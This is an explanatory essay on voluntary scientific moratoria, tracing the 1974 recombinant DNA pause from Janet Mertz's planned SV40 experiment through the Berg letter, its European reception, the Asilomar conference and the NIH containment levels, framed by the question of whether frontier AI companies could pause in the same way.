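# Voluntary scientific moratoria as fast international restraint, and whether AI companies could pause the same way

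## What a voluntary scientific moratorium is, and how to time one

In a voluntary scientific moratorium, or voluntary pause, researchers temporarily stop a defined kind of research without being legally required to. The best-known examples come from biology. In 1974 a committee of American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms). In 2012 influenza researchers suspended their experiments on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals. After news broke in November 2018 that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had created two babies from edited embryos, several leading researchers called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, which changes DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change.

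Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models at a given time. One of them, Anthropic, warned on 4 June 2026 that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days before. Biologists had paused research across borders without waiting for governments, so people began to ask whether AI companies could do the same. Fountain's *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (2026) identified the main difficulty, which is that no one wants to slow down unless everyone does.

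### The parts of a pause

There is little research on moratoria in general. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve from diplomacy and science, and found no earlier study that drew on more than two. They say anyone setting up a moratorium has to decide its scope (which activities stop), its actors (who adopts it and whom it binds) and the conditions for ending it. The adopters may bind only themselves or try to restrain others, as a government does when it halts work in laboratories it does not run. A group that binds itself can often enforce the halt only through moral pressure, whereas an outside authority may also have control over funding or legal power.

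The call is the public statement that requests a halt and defines its scope. The scope is hard to set while the science is still advancing. Drawing on the debate over human cloning in the late 1990s, Herzog and Parson argue that a broad halt stops valuable research that carries little of the risk, while a narrow one loses its effect as researchers find techniques its wording doesn't cover. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) chose a narrow scope in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, naming two types of experiment.

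The lifting condition is what must happen before work may resume. It can be a date, an event or a decision procedure. The influenza researchers began with a date sixty days away. Berg and colleagues preferred an event, asking scientists to wait until someone had better evaluated the hazards or developed ways to contain them. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, argue that an open-ended moratorium is a contradiction, since a moratorium by definition temporarily suspends something otherwise permitted.

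In practice, people do use "moratorium" to mean a ban. *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (Cook-Deegan, 1997), a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, describes this usage as "a ban I don't want to call a ban". One of its cases shows how a pause can become a ban without anyone announcing it. US regulations allowed federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation only after review by a federal ethics board. The board ceased to exist in 1980, no other body could give the approval, and the funding halt lasted until 1993. So when assessing any pause, it helps to check both that it has a condition for lifting it and that somebody has the job and the budget to meet that condition.

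### Funding freezes, disapproval and treaties

On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped releasing new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, here meaning experiments likely to make those viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The freeze covered every federal agency. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that this removed any impression that a scientist turned down by one agency might go to another. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Researchers had no say in the freeze, but it bound only those who took federal money. The government therefore needed a voluntary pause as well, and the document announcing the freeze encouraged scientists, whoever funded them, to join one on the same experiments. That request was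 a call in the sense used here.

When the US federal government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, the work continued in private centres funded by clinical fees and donations. Cook-Deegan cites a 1988 finding by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the research by refusing to fund it.

The line between a freeze and a voluntary pause is not perfectly clear, and probably can't be, because scientists who agree to stop usually know that they depend on the people who pay their salaries.

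According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold support from anyone who ignored its later guidelines. A halt still counts as voluntary if no rule penalizes people for continuing, even if they suspect they would lose something by doing so.

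A statement of disapproval is weaker than a moratorium because its signatories judge some work wrong or premature without asking anyone to stop a defined activity until a stated condition is met. Some gene-editing researchers signed such a statement in 2015, but it did not prevent the births of gene-edited babies in 2018. In March 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that signatories of that statement were among those calling for a global moratorium. Their call, as UNAM Global reproduced it, has the parts of a moratorium: a defined activity (all clinical uses of heritable editing), a fixed initial period and conditions for what follows. Unusually, the signatories asked nations to commit themselves voluntarily, so in a country that agreed, the government would refuse to allow the work and scientists would not be free to choose.

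Requests for secrecy also fall outside the definition. Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 appeal with one from 1939, in which a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data but not to stop their experiments.

A moratorium can exist with or without a treaty, which is an agreement that binds states under international law. The halt on commercial whaling, one of Herzog and Parson's twelve cases, operates under a treaty. When Herzog and Parson wrote in 2016, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing a moratorium on weapons tests, although no comprehensive test-ban treaty was in force.

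### Four intervals

How fast a pause worked depends on which interval one measures. Four intervals cover a case from the first worry to rules with penalties.

| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to call | A group of practitioners first puts the worry on record | The request to stop appears in public |
| Call to halt | The request to stop appears in public | The people it covers have stopped, or have declined to start |
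| Halt to lifting | The work stops | Those behind the pause announce that most of the work may resume |
| Call to enforceable rules | The request to stop appears in public | Some body can penalise a breach |

The alarm is the hardest of these dates to fix. Cook-Deegan traces worry about recombinant DNA to June 1971, when a graduate student described a planned experiment at a summer course, and then to June 1973, when a scientific conference discussed the matter and its chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences. Scientists issued their call in July 1974, about three years after the first date and thirteen months after the second. The later date is better for comparing cases, because private doubts turn up in almost any field and leave few records. But it makes the scientists look quicker, because it leaves out two years in which some of them already knew of the problem.

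The date of the call should be the day it was published, because researchers in other countries could hardly comply with it before then. Berg's committee agreed on its request in April 1974 and published it on 26 July. Using the April date would shorten the interval from alarm to call and add three months to the time everyone else appeared to take to respond.

A halt is hard to date because nobody publishes a notice when an experiment doesn't take place. When the people announcing the moratorium are the ones doing the work, as with the 39 influenza researchers of 2012, the call and the halt fall on the same day for the signatories. When they are asking others to stop, the evidence of a halt is mostly the absence of known breaches. Cook-Deegan writes only that no violations of the voluntary recombinant DNA pause "are known to have occurred". That is good evidence in a small field whose members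 watch one another closely, but weaker where work is secret.

How quickly scientists can comply also depends on whether they have already started the work. Berg and colleagues asked scientists not to start experiments, which is easier to obey immediately than a request to shut down a project halfway through. In 1997 several scientific societies adopted five-year moratoria on human cloning, when no one could yet clone a human being. Compliance was immediate, but we can infer very little from it about how fast researchers can give up work they are already doing.

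The end of a moratorium can also be hard to date. Organisers may let most of the work resume but hold back the most dangerous part, or let it resume in some countries before others. Dating the end from the announcement keeps cases comparable, but the first resumed experiment may come much later if laboratories must first build new facilities or wait for approval.

Enforceable rules followed the call for a moratorium by two years, if losing a grant counts as enforcement. The NIH issued its recombinant DNA guidelines in July 1976 and could withhold grants from scientists who broke them. If only a statute counts, enforceable rules never came, because none of the legal controls that legislators proposed during the 1970s became law, according to the National Library of Medicine. Loss of funding is the more sensible threshold because it is a severe punishment for most academic scientists, but it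 doesn't apply to anyone with private money.

### Why treaties take longer

To make a treaty, governments negotiate a text and adopt it. States then sign, which signals that they mean to join, and ratify, which is the formal consent each gives under its own constitutional procedure. Only when enough of them have ratified does the treaty enter into force and bind those that have joined. All these steps are needed because states are sovereign. No country may impose its law on another, as Kaan and colleagues explain, so supporters have to win each one over separately, and in some countries the legislature must then turn the treaty into domestic law before it has any effect there. Kaan and colleagues warn that in a fast-moving science the text may be obsolete by the time this is finished. They also think a moratorium on heritable editing would be imprudent, and favour professional norms that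 scientists keep revising.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, shows how long a treaty can take. According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, negotiations ran from 1969 to 28 September 1971. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, almost three years later. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of its three depositaries, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union. The wait for those three probably set the date, since they completed their ratifications only in early 1975 and more than 40 states were parties on the first day.

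The start date is as hard to determine for the convention as it is for a moratorium. The convention took three years counting from its opening for signature, and about six counting from the start of negotiations. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in a United Nations introductory note to the convention, starts from 1966 proposals in the General Assembly, which would make it more than eight years.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which deals with genetically modified organisms, including their shipment between countries, took a little over seven years to go from the first working group meeting to entry into force. The working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999, according to doc.surf's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* reports that states adopted the protocol on 29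 January 2000 and that it entered into force 43 months later, on 11 September 2003. The last ninety days were a waiting period that began with the fiftieth ratification, and that period alone was longer than the sixty days for which the influenza researchers first agreed to stop.

A voluntary pause looks very quick compared with these figures. The recombinant DNA pause began and ended while the Biological Weapons Convention was still awaiting ratifications. But a treaty creates legal obligations, so it should be compared with the time from the call for a pause to enforceable rules, and that difference is smaller. Treaties are also meant to last. The Biological Weapons Convention has no expiry date, although a state may withdraw from it and, as Tuzmukhamedov notes, it has no verification regime (a standing arrangement for checking that parties comply).

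The extra years a treaty takes don't guarantee that everyone joins. A holdout is a capable person, laboratory, company or country that stays outside a halt, and treaties have holdouts too. Genetically modified varieties make up most of the planting of several major crops in the United States, yet when the Cartagena Protocol had 159 ratifications, the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina had not ratified it.

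## How a published letter halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974

### A private objection

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York about an experiment she was planning. She would join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome. She would then put the combination into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz had reservations about the work but chose it partly for its possible benefits to cancer research. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria could give people cancer and called Berg to object.

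According to Cobb (2025) in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg dismissed the worry at first. But he then consulted colleagues, and most of them sided with Pollack. One was the MIT virologist David Baltimore. In the notes to Grace's (2015) case study, *The Asilomar Conference*, Baltimore recalls that they thought the probability of a hazard was small "but could not argue that it was zero". Berg suspended the experiment that winter, and Mertz found other ways to study SV40.

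Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature*, three years before Berg's committee published one. They proposed that scientists give up part of their right to follow their curiosity regardless of consequences, and ask whether anyone needed to do each such experiment. They never sent the letter because they feared that James Watson, who directed Cold Spring Harbor, would take it as criticism and retaliate, according to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), which prints an extract. Watson later signed the 1974 letter.

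Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory and put it at a disadvantage. In June 1972 Mertz and Ronald Davis showed that the enzyme EcoRI, which cuts DNA at a particular sequence, made it easy to join almost any two pieces of DNA. Mertz could have tried to be the first to clone a gene, but when asked at a meeting that August whether she had put her molecules into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised them in an autoclave because of the hazard. The following March Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the same enzyme to join bacterial plasmids, which *E. coli* then copied. Yi argues that the suspension in Berg's laboratory gave them the opportunity. By October 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had cloned frog DNA in bacteria with Cohen and Boyer. Berg learned of it only afterwards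 and was upset that his group had lost its priority.

### The alarm of June 1973

Boyer described the plasmid experiment at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private meeting of about 140 molecular biologists in New Hampshire. Time credits Cohen with the talk, but Yi reports that Cohen had wanted to keep the result quiet until it was published.

Sources disagree about the month of the conference. The January 1976 *Chronology of Major Events Associated with Formulation of Policy on Recombinant DNA* gives 11 to 15 July 1973, whereas Yi gives 11 to 15 June. June is almost certainly right. Maxine Singer, who co-chaired the meeting, placed it in June when she wrote about it in 1975. The chronology's heading for the entry is "June-September 1973", so "July" looks like a typing error. The weekdays also fit June better, since a five-day meeting is more likely to start on a Monday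 (11 June) than on a Wednesday (11 July).

Some of those present pointed out the dangers straight away, and informal discussion continued that evening. The next morning, the last of the meeting, an overwhelming majority of participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, the honorary society that advises the US government on science, and ask it to set up a study group. A smaller but still substantial majority voted to publish the letter in *Science*. Singer and her co-chair, Dieter Söll of Yale, signed it, and it appeared on 21 September. They warned that some hybrid molecules might be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public, and suggested that the Academy consider guidelines, but did not ask anyone to stop work.

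The Academy passed the problem to Berg, who met six colleagues at MIT on 17 April 1974, ten months after the Gordon Conference. The group agreed within a day to ask for a temporary halt, and its published call appeared three months later.

The matter had become more pressing since the previous summer. Scientists were requesting plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, so his laboratory's restraint had evidently not discouraged others. Berg told Time, "I was really shocked." The group also discussed Morrow's frog experiment, which suggested that bacteria could copy and perhaps express genes from any organism, including dangerous ones.

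Publication took another three months. By then four more people had signed, including Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method. That brought the total to eleven, and the Academy had made the group one of its official committees.

### What the eleven asked for

The signatories addressed scientists throughout the world and divided the experiments as follows.

| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Using plasmids to give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they do not already have | Defer |
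| Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that can copy itself in a cell | Defer |
| Joining DNA from animal cells to plasmids or to the DNA of phages (viruses that infect bacteria) | Weigh carefully |

They urged caution about animal cells because DNA from many of them contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. They did not rule out such work, but wrote that scientists should not undertake it "lightly".

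They also asked the NIH director to set up a committee that would oversee research into the hazards, develop ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. And they called for an international meeting early the next year, where scientists would review progress and discuss how to deal with the dangers. That meeting became the Asilomar conference of February 1975.

The pause covered two types of experiment, though sources disagree about the number. In the body of her study, Grace says the moratorium delayed three. But one of her notes quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote that the committee recommended postponing the first two and gave the third only a "handle with care". Krimsky's count matches the letter's wording. The National Library of Medicine overstates the pause further by describing a moratorium on recombinant DNA research as a whole, when most such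 research remained open.

In an interview reproduced in Grace's notes, Baltimore explained why the committee asked for a halt to only two types of experiment. The case against those two was obvious enough for people to accept without much thought. The arguments about animal DNA were more convoluted and the information vaguer, and the committee expected much more trouble getting its statement accepted if it took a strong line on those experiments. Richard Roblin, another signatory, recalled a different argument, that the committee's concern should reflect what scientists knew rather than what they didn't. They had some idea how a tumour virus might behave inside a bacterium, but no idea how an unidentified stretch of animal DNA would. Roblin also remembered that some people opposed any moratorium because they regarded free inquiry as an absolute right.

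Much of the scientific excitement was also about the third category, which included Morrow, Cohen and Boyer's frog experiment and the prospect of bacteria that could manufacture human insulin. Deferring it would have been a far greater sacrifice for the signatories and their readers. Yet according to Yi, scientists preparing for the Asilomar conference a few months later judged experiments with DNA from higher organisms to be the most hazardous, because those organisms might carry dormant tumour viruses. So the scope of the pause depended at least as much on what researchers would accept as on where the danger seemed greatest.

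### How the request crossed the Atlantic

Leading European researchers knew about the letter's recommendations about two months before it was published. Most of what historians have established about their response comes from *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), which studies the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of prominent scientists that ran fellowships and courses with government money. At an EMBO workshop in Ghent on 20–24 May 1974, the signatory Daniel Nathans outlined the recommendations, and the audience generally agreed with them. Baltimore did the same at Cold Spring Harbor shortly afterwards. His audience included two members of EMBO's council, Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, who both intended to use the new methods. With ten other members, they wrote to EMBO's secretary general, John Kendrew, urging EMBO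 to consider safety recommendations and to provide special laboratories for risky work. Kendrew's first response was slow and non-committal.

The earlier Singer-Söll letter had already had some effect in Britain. Kornberg (1974), a biochemist at the University of Leicester, wrote to Berg on 11 June asking rather urgently for help, and mentioned having taken that letter to a couple of committees. This was possible because the Gordon Conference had voted, in its second vote, to publish the letter.

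Berg held a press conference on 18 July, and the British journal *Nature* printed the letter the next day, according to the *Chronology*. The call therefore became public about a week before the usual date of 26 July, when the letter appeared in *Science*, though a week makes little difference to a process that took more than a year. The committee also published the text in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Publishing on both sides of the Atlantic gave European scientists the request directly and at the same time as the Americans.

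Institutions responded within ten days of Berg's press conference. On the day itself, the director of the NIH, Robert Stone, promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations. The next day Kendrew, after consulting EMBO's chairman Niels Jerne and other council members, wrote to Berg in support. He particularly welcomed the international meeting and offered to help organise it. By 27 July Britain had a working party under Lord Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge University. According to Hansard (1975), the record of the British Parliament, the Advisory Board for the Research Councils set it up to assess the benefits and hazards of the techniques. But neither EMBO's support nor the working party obliged any European scientist to stop anything.

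Sydney Brenner, of the UK Medical Research Council in Cambridge, linked the British and American discussions. He gave written evidence to Ashby's working party, joined Berg's committee for the conference in September, and kept Berg informed of developments in Britain. On 5 November Ashby (1974) wrote to Berg that the working party agreed the pause had been valuable because it had prompted researchers to assess the situation. Its members also expected containment of the kind already used for dangerous pathogens to reduce the hazards. Their report, published in January 1975, was optimistic. Ashby's letter shows that British experts regarded the pause as real and useful while it was still in effect, although he did not say which laboratories had changed their plans.

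Not everyone in Europe welcomed the moratorium. Weissmann told an interviewer in 1975 that one colleague had suspected the Americans of setting up a "closed shop". The colleague suspected that they had obtained very interesting first results and would probably go on exploring them while the moratorium kept everyone else from taking up the technique. Weissmann did not say the suspicion was justified. Cassata and de Chadarevian report a wider fear in EMBO that the moratorium would leave Europe further behind.

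Jerne also had reservations about the moratorium. In August he told a medical newspaper that simply calling a halt did not necessarily solve anything. He described his Basel institute's project to put human antibody genes into a bacterium as entirely harmless. Experiments with human DNA fell under the advice to weigh experiments carefully, so he could have continued the project without breaking the moratorium. This narrow scope probably helped the pause survive such opinions, because a sceptic like Jerne could comply without giving up his project.

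### Was it universally observed?

The claim that everyone complied comes largely from people who had called for action. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed", despite widespread consternation about the restrictions and how the committee had announced them. Berg repeated the statement in 2004, and the National Library of Medicine uses the same two words. Grace also reports universal compliance, but her notes lead back to the 1995 and 2004 articles. The later sources therefore add little independent evidence. Berg and Singer were well placed to hear of breaches, but they also had reason to be proud of the episode.

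Nobody checked whether scientists were observing the pause. The signatories asked for no inspections and no register of experiments. On 7 October 1974 the NIH established the advisory committee they wanted, but its job was to advise, and it did not meet until the end of February 1975, when the pause was ending.

A scientist who broke the pause would still have had trouble benefiting from doing so. Academic researchers gain credit by publishing, and publishing an experiment of either deferred type would have exposed its author. It is therefore unlikely that any university laboratory carried out a substantial programme of deferred work undetected. This is weaker evidence against a few trial runs that never led to a paper.

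In early 1977, when the NIH guidelines were in force, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, the researcher had misunderstood the plasmid's status, and colleagues kept using the clones for a time after discovering the error. The case became public because rumours reached a reporter and the university investigated. Since it took rumours to expose a breach of written rules at one of the field's leading laboratories, breaches of an earlier, unwritten rule might never have become known.

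"Universally" also covers fewer people than it suggests. Cobb points out that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate over recombinant DNA. Only those who had the technique, or would soon have it, had anything to give up. Cook-Deegan's statement that no violations are known is a better summary for civilian science.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, had launched a secret programme, FERMENT, before the Asilomar conference to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA, according to Cobb, who cites Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet weapons effort. A note in Grace's study cites the Federation of American Scientists for evidence, which emerged after the Soviet Union collapsed, that Soviet weapons scientists had used recombinant methods. Research reportedly under way included bacteria and viruses with greater virulence and with resistance to existing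 antibiotics. The signatories' first request had been that scientists everywhere defer experiments giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

This evidence does not show that a Soviet laboratory performed any of the deferred experiments between July 1974 and February 1975. The programme may have been recruiting staff and equipping buildings. But the Soviet Union was still a holdout, because it started the programme during the worldwide request for restraint or shortly before it.

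Berg told Grace that Western scientists at the time often suspected the Russians of such research and thought the Americans might be doing it too, but felt there was little they could usefully say about it. A treaty probably would not have done better, since the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention after it had launched FERMENT.

### Why scientists complied

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to find out what the episode could teach people preparing for the risks of AI. She interviewed Berg and Baltimore and drew heavily on Krimsky's 1982 history. Her main conclusion is that the episode depended mostly on informal social mechanisms. She acknowledges that this is a judgement about a complicated situation and provides only one data point on how well social pressure enforces burdensome rules. She also lists factors that participants and observers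 thought important. Many concern the Asilomar conference and the guidelines that followed, so not all of them help explain why researchers stopped their experiments in July 1974.

The signatories' standing mattered. Krimsky wrote that the list "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Baltimore had been unsure that even such a group could bring about a moratorium, because there was no precedent. The Academy's backing helped, and so did the sacrifice several signatories were making. Cohen, Boyer, Davis and Berg were among the people best able to do the deferred experiments. Competitors who believed they would hold off could therefore comply without expecting them to get further ahead on that work, but some Europeans did not believe them.

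The field was also small. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspected that this made voluntary agreement easier than it would be today, when competition and commercial pressure are more intense. In a small field, people hear about each other's plans early. Pollack had learned of the SV40 experiment before Mertz could do it, and requests for plasmids revealed what other laboratories intended. Supplying materials gave the leading laboratories some influence over newcomers, but probably not much, since the reagents, as Berg recalled, were all available commercially.

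Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack said he was free to worry because his career did not depend on the technique, and that if he had been using it, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. Because this bias also makes people scrutinise their colleagues' work, anyone who ignored the pause risked their reputation and could expect objections from colleagues who had stopped.

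The political climate also added to this. Protests over scientists' part in the Vietnam War had people on American campuses debating scientists' public responsibilities, and the atomic bomb was a familiar example of what could go wrong. Mertz said she had thought about the bomb when she decided against her experiment, and that she did not want to be responsible for even a tiny chance of killing a million people.

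Participants and critics most often say that scientists restrained themselves in the hope of avoiding government regulation. The evidence for this is strong for the Asilomar conference, where Brenner repeatedly warned that doing nothing would lead to government interference, and for 1976, when Singer wrote that she and her colleagues were trying to stop any interest in legislation. The evidence is thin for the summer of 1974. Some scientists even expected the opposite effect, and one complained that the letter and the planned meeting were an open invitation to bureaucracy.

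The influence of funding is harder to assess. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH provided more than 90 per cent of the funding for this research, and Stone publicly promised to act on the recommendations the day Berg announced them. Researchers who depended on NIH grants might well have thought it unwise to carry on. But Grace notes that people complied even though nobody enforced the moratorium. The threat of losing a grant became explicit only with the 1976 guidelines.

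Finally, the pause looked short. The signatories had asked for a meeting early in 1975, so researchers could expect a decision within about eight months, and most of them could do other recombinant work in the meantime. But Watson remembered being depressed at the time of Asilomar because he couldn't tell whether the delay would last six months or several years. It was about two years before he could do the work he wanted. By his own account he waited, although by then he had firmly changed his mind about the letter he had signed.

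Of these explanations, the signatories' standing and how little scientists had to give up probably mattered most in the first weeks. Both were in place the day the letter came out, whereas the fear of legislation grew with the public debate. Scientists had little to give up partly because the committee had left out the experiments they would have been most reluctant to stop.

### A patent application during the pause

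Even so, scientists had more and more to lose by holding back. In May 1974 the frog experiment became public, and *The New York Times* reported that bacteria might one day produce insulin for diabetics. The article caught the attention of Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford. He approached Berg, who had reservations about patenting academic work, and Cohen, who hesitated and then agreed. Cohen submitted a formal description of the invention on 24 June, a month before the moratorium letter appeared in *Science* with his name on it. In November, with the filing deadline close, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer.

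The patent application did not breach the moratorium, because it covered a method, and the signatories had asked scientists to put off certain experiments, not to give up rights in earlier ones. But it put Stanford in an awkward position, because four of the eleven signatories worked there. Reimers wrote to a Stanford administrator on 10 February 1975 that the university was seeking a patent while advising the scientific community to "go slow" with related research. According to Yi, the options discussed in Berg's office included dropping the patent, transferring it to an outside body and going ahead with it. Cohen wrote that he would not gain personally from the patent.

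Scientists who had worked on the experiments also objected. Stanford's lawyer asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors to sign away any claim to be inventors, and two of them, Morrow and Robert Helling, refused. On 23 January 1975 Morrow wrote to Berg about the patent, and asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that the NIH had largely paid for. He also insisted that the patent must not restrict other scientists' recombinant DNA research.

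Berg worried that publicity about the patent application would derail the safety discussions at Asilomar. The application did not become widely known among recombinant DNA researchers before or during the conference. Helling tried to raise it with Cohen there, but Cohen refused to discuss it. The Europeans who suspected a closed shop had been worried about a head start in research. They might have been much harder to persuade if they had known that two signatories of the moratorium stood to be named as inventors of the whole technique. On 31 March 1975, about a month after the conference, the US patent office allowed most of the claims on the process in an initial decision. A year later Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs using the technique.

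## How the recombinant DNA pause was replaced by safety rules

Under the 1974 letter, the pause would end once scientists either understood the hazards better or had adequate ways to contain them. By February 1975 they had learned little more about the hazards, partly because measuring them required the kind of experiment they feared. At the Asilomar conference that month, they chose containment, agreeing to estimate the risk of each kind of experiment and to carry it out behind barriers strong enough for that risk.

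### Who came to Asilomar

The conference opened on Monday 24 February 1975 in Pacific Grove, California, and had to finish by noon on Thursday. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people doing or considering recombinant DNA research, along with experts on the hazards. Berg decided the final list himself, according to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson directed the NIH when it issued its guidelines in 1976, so he was not neutral, but he worked from the conference tapes and interviews with participants.

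The organisers of the Asilomar meeting excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings. GMWatch (2025), a campaign website, quotes the historian Charles Weiner's comment that the meeting focused "on the means, not the ends". Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had by then secretly started its FERMENT weapons programme. Five Soviet scientists attended, and at the close their spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. A debate at Asilomar would hardly have exposed the programme, but the participants wrote rules to prevent accidents, which do nothing to restrain people who want to make dangerous organisms.

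The most vocal scientific opponents of the research were also absent. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say in the decision. The participants received copies on Wednesday morning but never formally discussed the letter.

### Three days of biology and an evening of law

Most of the conference resembled an ordinary scientific meeting. Alexander Capron, one of four lawyers present, told Michigan Public (2025) that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". Three working groups presented safety proposals, one each on plasmids and phages, animal viruses, and DNA from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, such as animals and plants).

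The plasmid group's long list of restrictions annoyed many listeners. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which of the group's members had experience handling organisms that could cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little. Watson called for the moratorium to end without such restrictions. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter.

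The virus group at first thought most experiments could go ahead under existing precautions for cancer viruses. Andrew Lewis of the NIH was the only member who disagreed. He wanted to wait for safer vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry foreign DNA into a cell). A day later, the whole group agreed that such experiments needed weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories.

The idea of weakening the organisms did much to end the deadlock. On Tuesday afternoon Brenner led a session on biological containment, the use of bacteria, plasmids and phages that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Some specialists in the phage lambda worked late that night and had designed a safer version by morning. Researchers could now see a way to reduce the danger using genetics, the field they knew best.

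On Wednesday evening, three of the lawyers spoke for twenty minutes each. Dworkin, who spoke on liability, later published his own account, *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978). He told the scientists that they might have to pay damages if their work injured anyone, and described how workers' compensation and workplace safety regulators might affect them. He wrote that the scientists found this "novel, shocking, and frightening", though lawyers would have found it elementary. He advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control.

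The organisers spent most of that night drafting a conference statement. The next day, several told Dworkin that the legal session had strongly influenced it. Dworkin may have overestimated the influence of his own talk, but Fredrickson also concluded that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. By this point, fear of outside regulation was clearly influencing the scientists.

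### The vote Berg did not want

On Thursday morning each participant received the draft, which was about 2,500 words. Someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he preferred to find a consensus more informally. Brenner then proposed testing reactions to one statement: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands.

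The participants then argued over the details, and Berg took further votes when they seemed useful. People proposed amendments too quickly for others to write them down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were "railroading" the meeting, though Dworkin heard no one else object in those terms. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Cohen, Watson, Lederberg and one or two others voted against it.

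Two of the eleven people who had called for the pause opposed the terms on which it ended. A very large majority still approved them, but the text kept changing during the morning, and the organisers redrafted it afterwards. They also dropped one section, which applied mainly to American institutions, because the participants had never discussed it.

The pause lasted 216 days, counting from the letter's appearance in *Science*. The day after the pause ended, the NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. American researchers therefore had almost no gap between the pause and the rules that replaced it.

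### Matching barriers to risks

In June 1975, the organisers published the final version as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). It set out two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of experimental design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, and described suitable precautions for each. They admitted that the first risk estimates would be difficult and intuitive, so they recommended starting with strict precautions and adjusting them as knowledge improved.

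Under this scheme, scientists could end the pause without agreeing on how dangerous the work was. Those who thought an experiment harmless and those who feared it could both accept doing it in a more secure laboratory for the time being. They could not have compromised this way if the only options had been to allow the experiment or forbid it.

The NIH turned the four grades into a more detailed system of two scales, which Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. The P levels applied to the laboratory and the EK levels to the organisms. EK was short for *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain.

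| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as limiting airborne droplets |
| P3 | Safety cabinets and a laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12 bacteria with existing plasmids or phages |
| EK2 | Bacteria or vectors so weakened that the inserted DNA would survive outside the laboratory in at most about one in 100 million cases |
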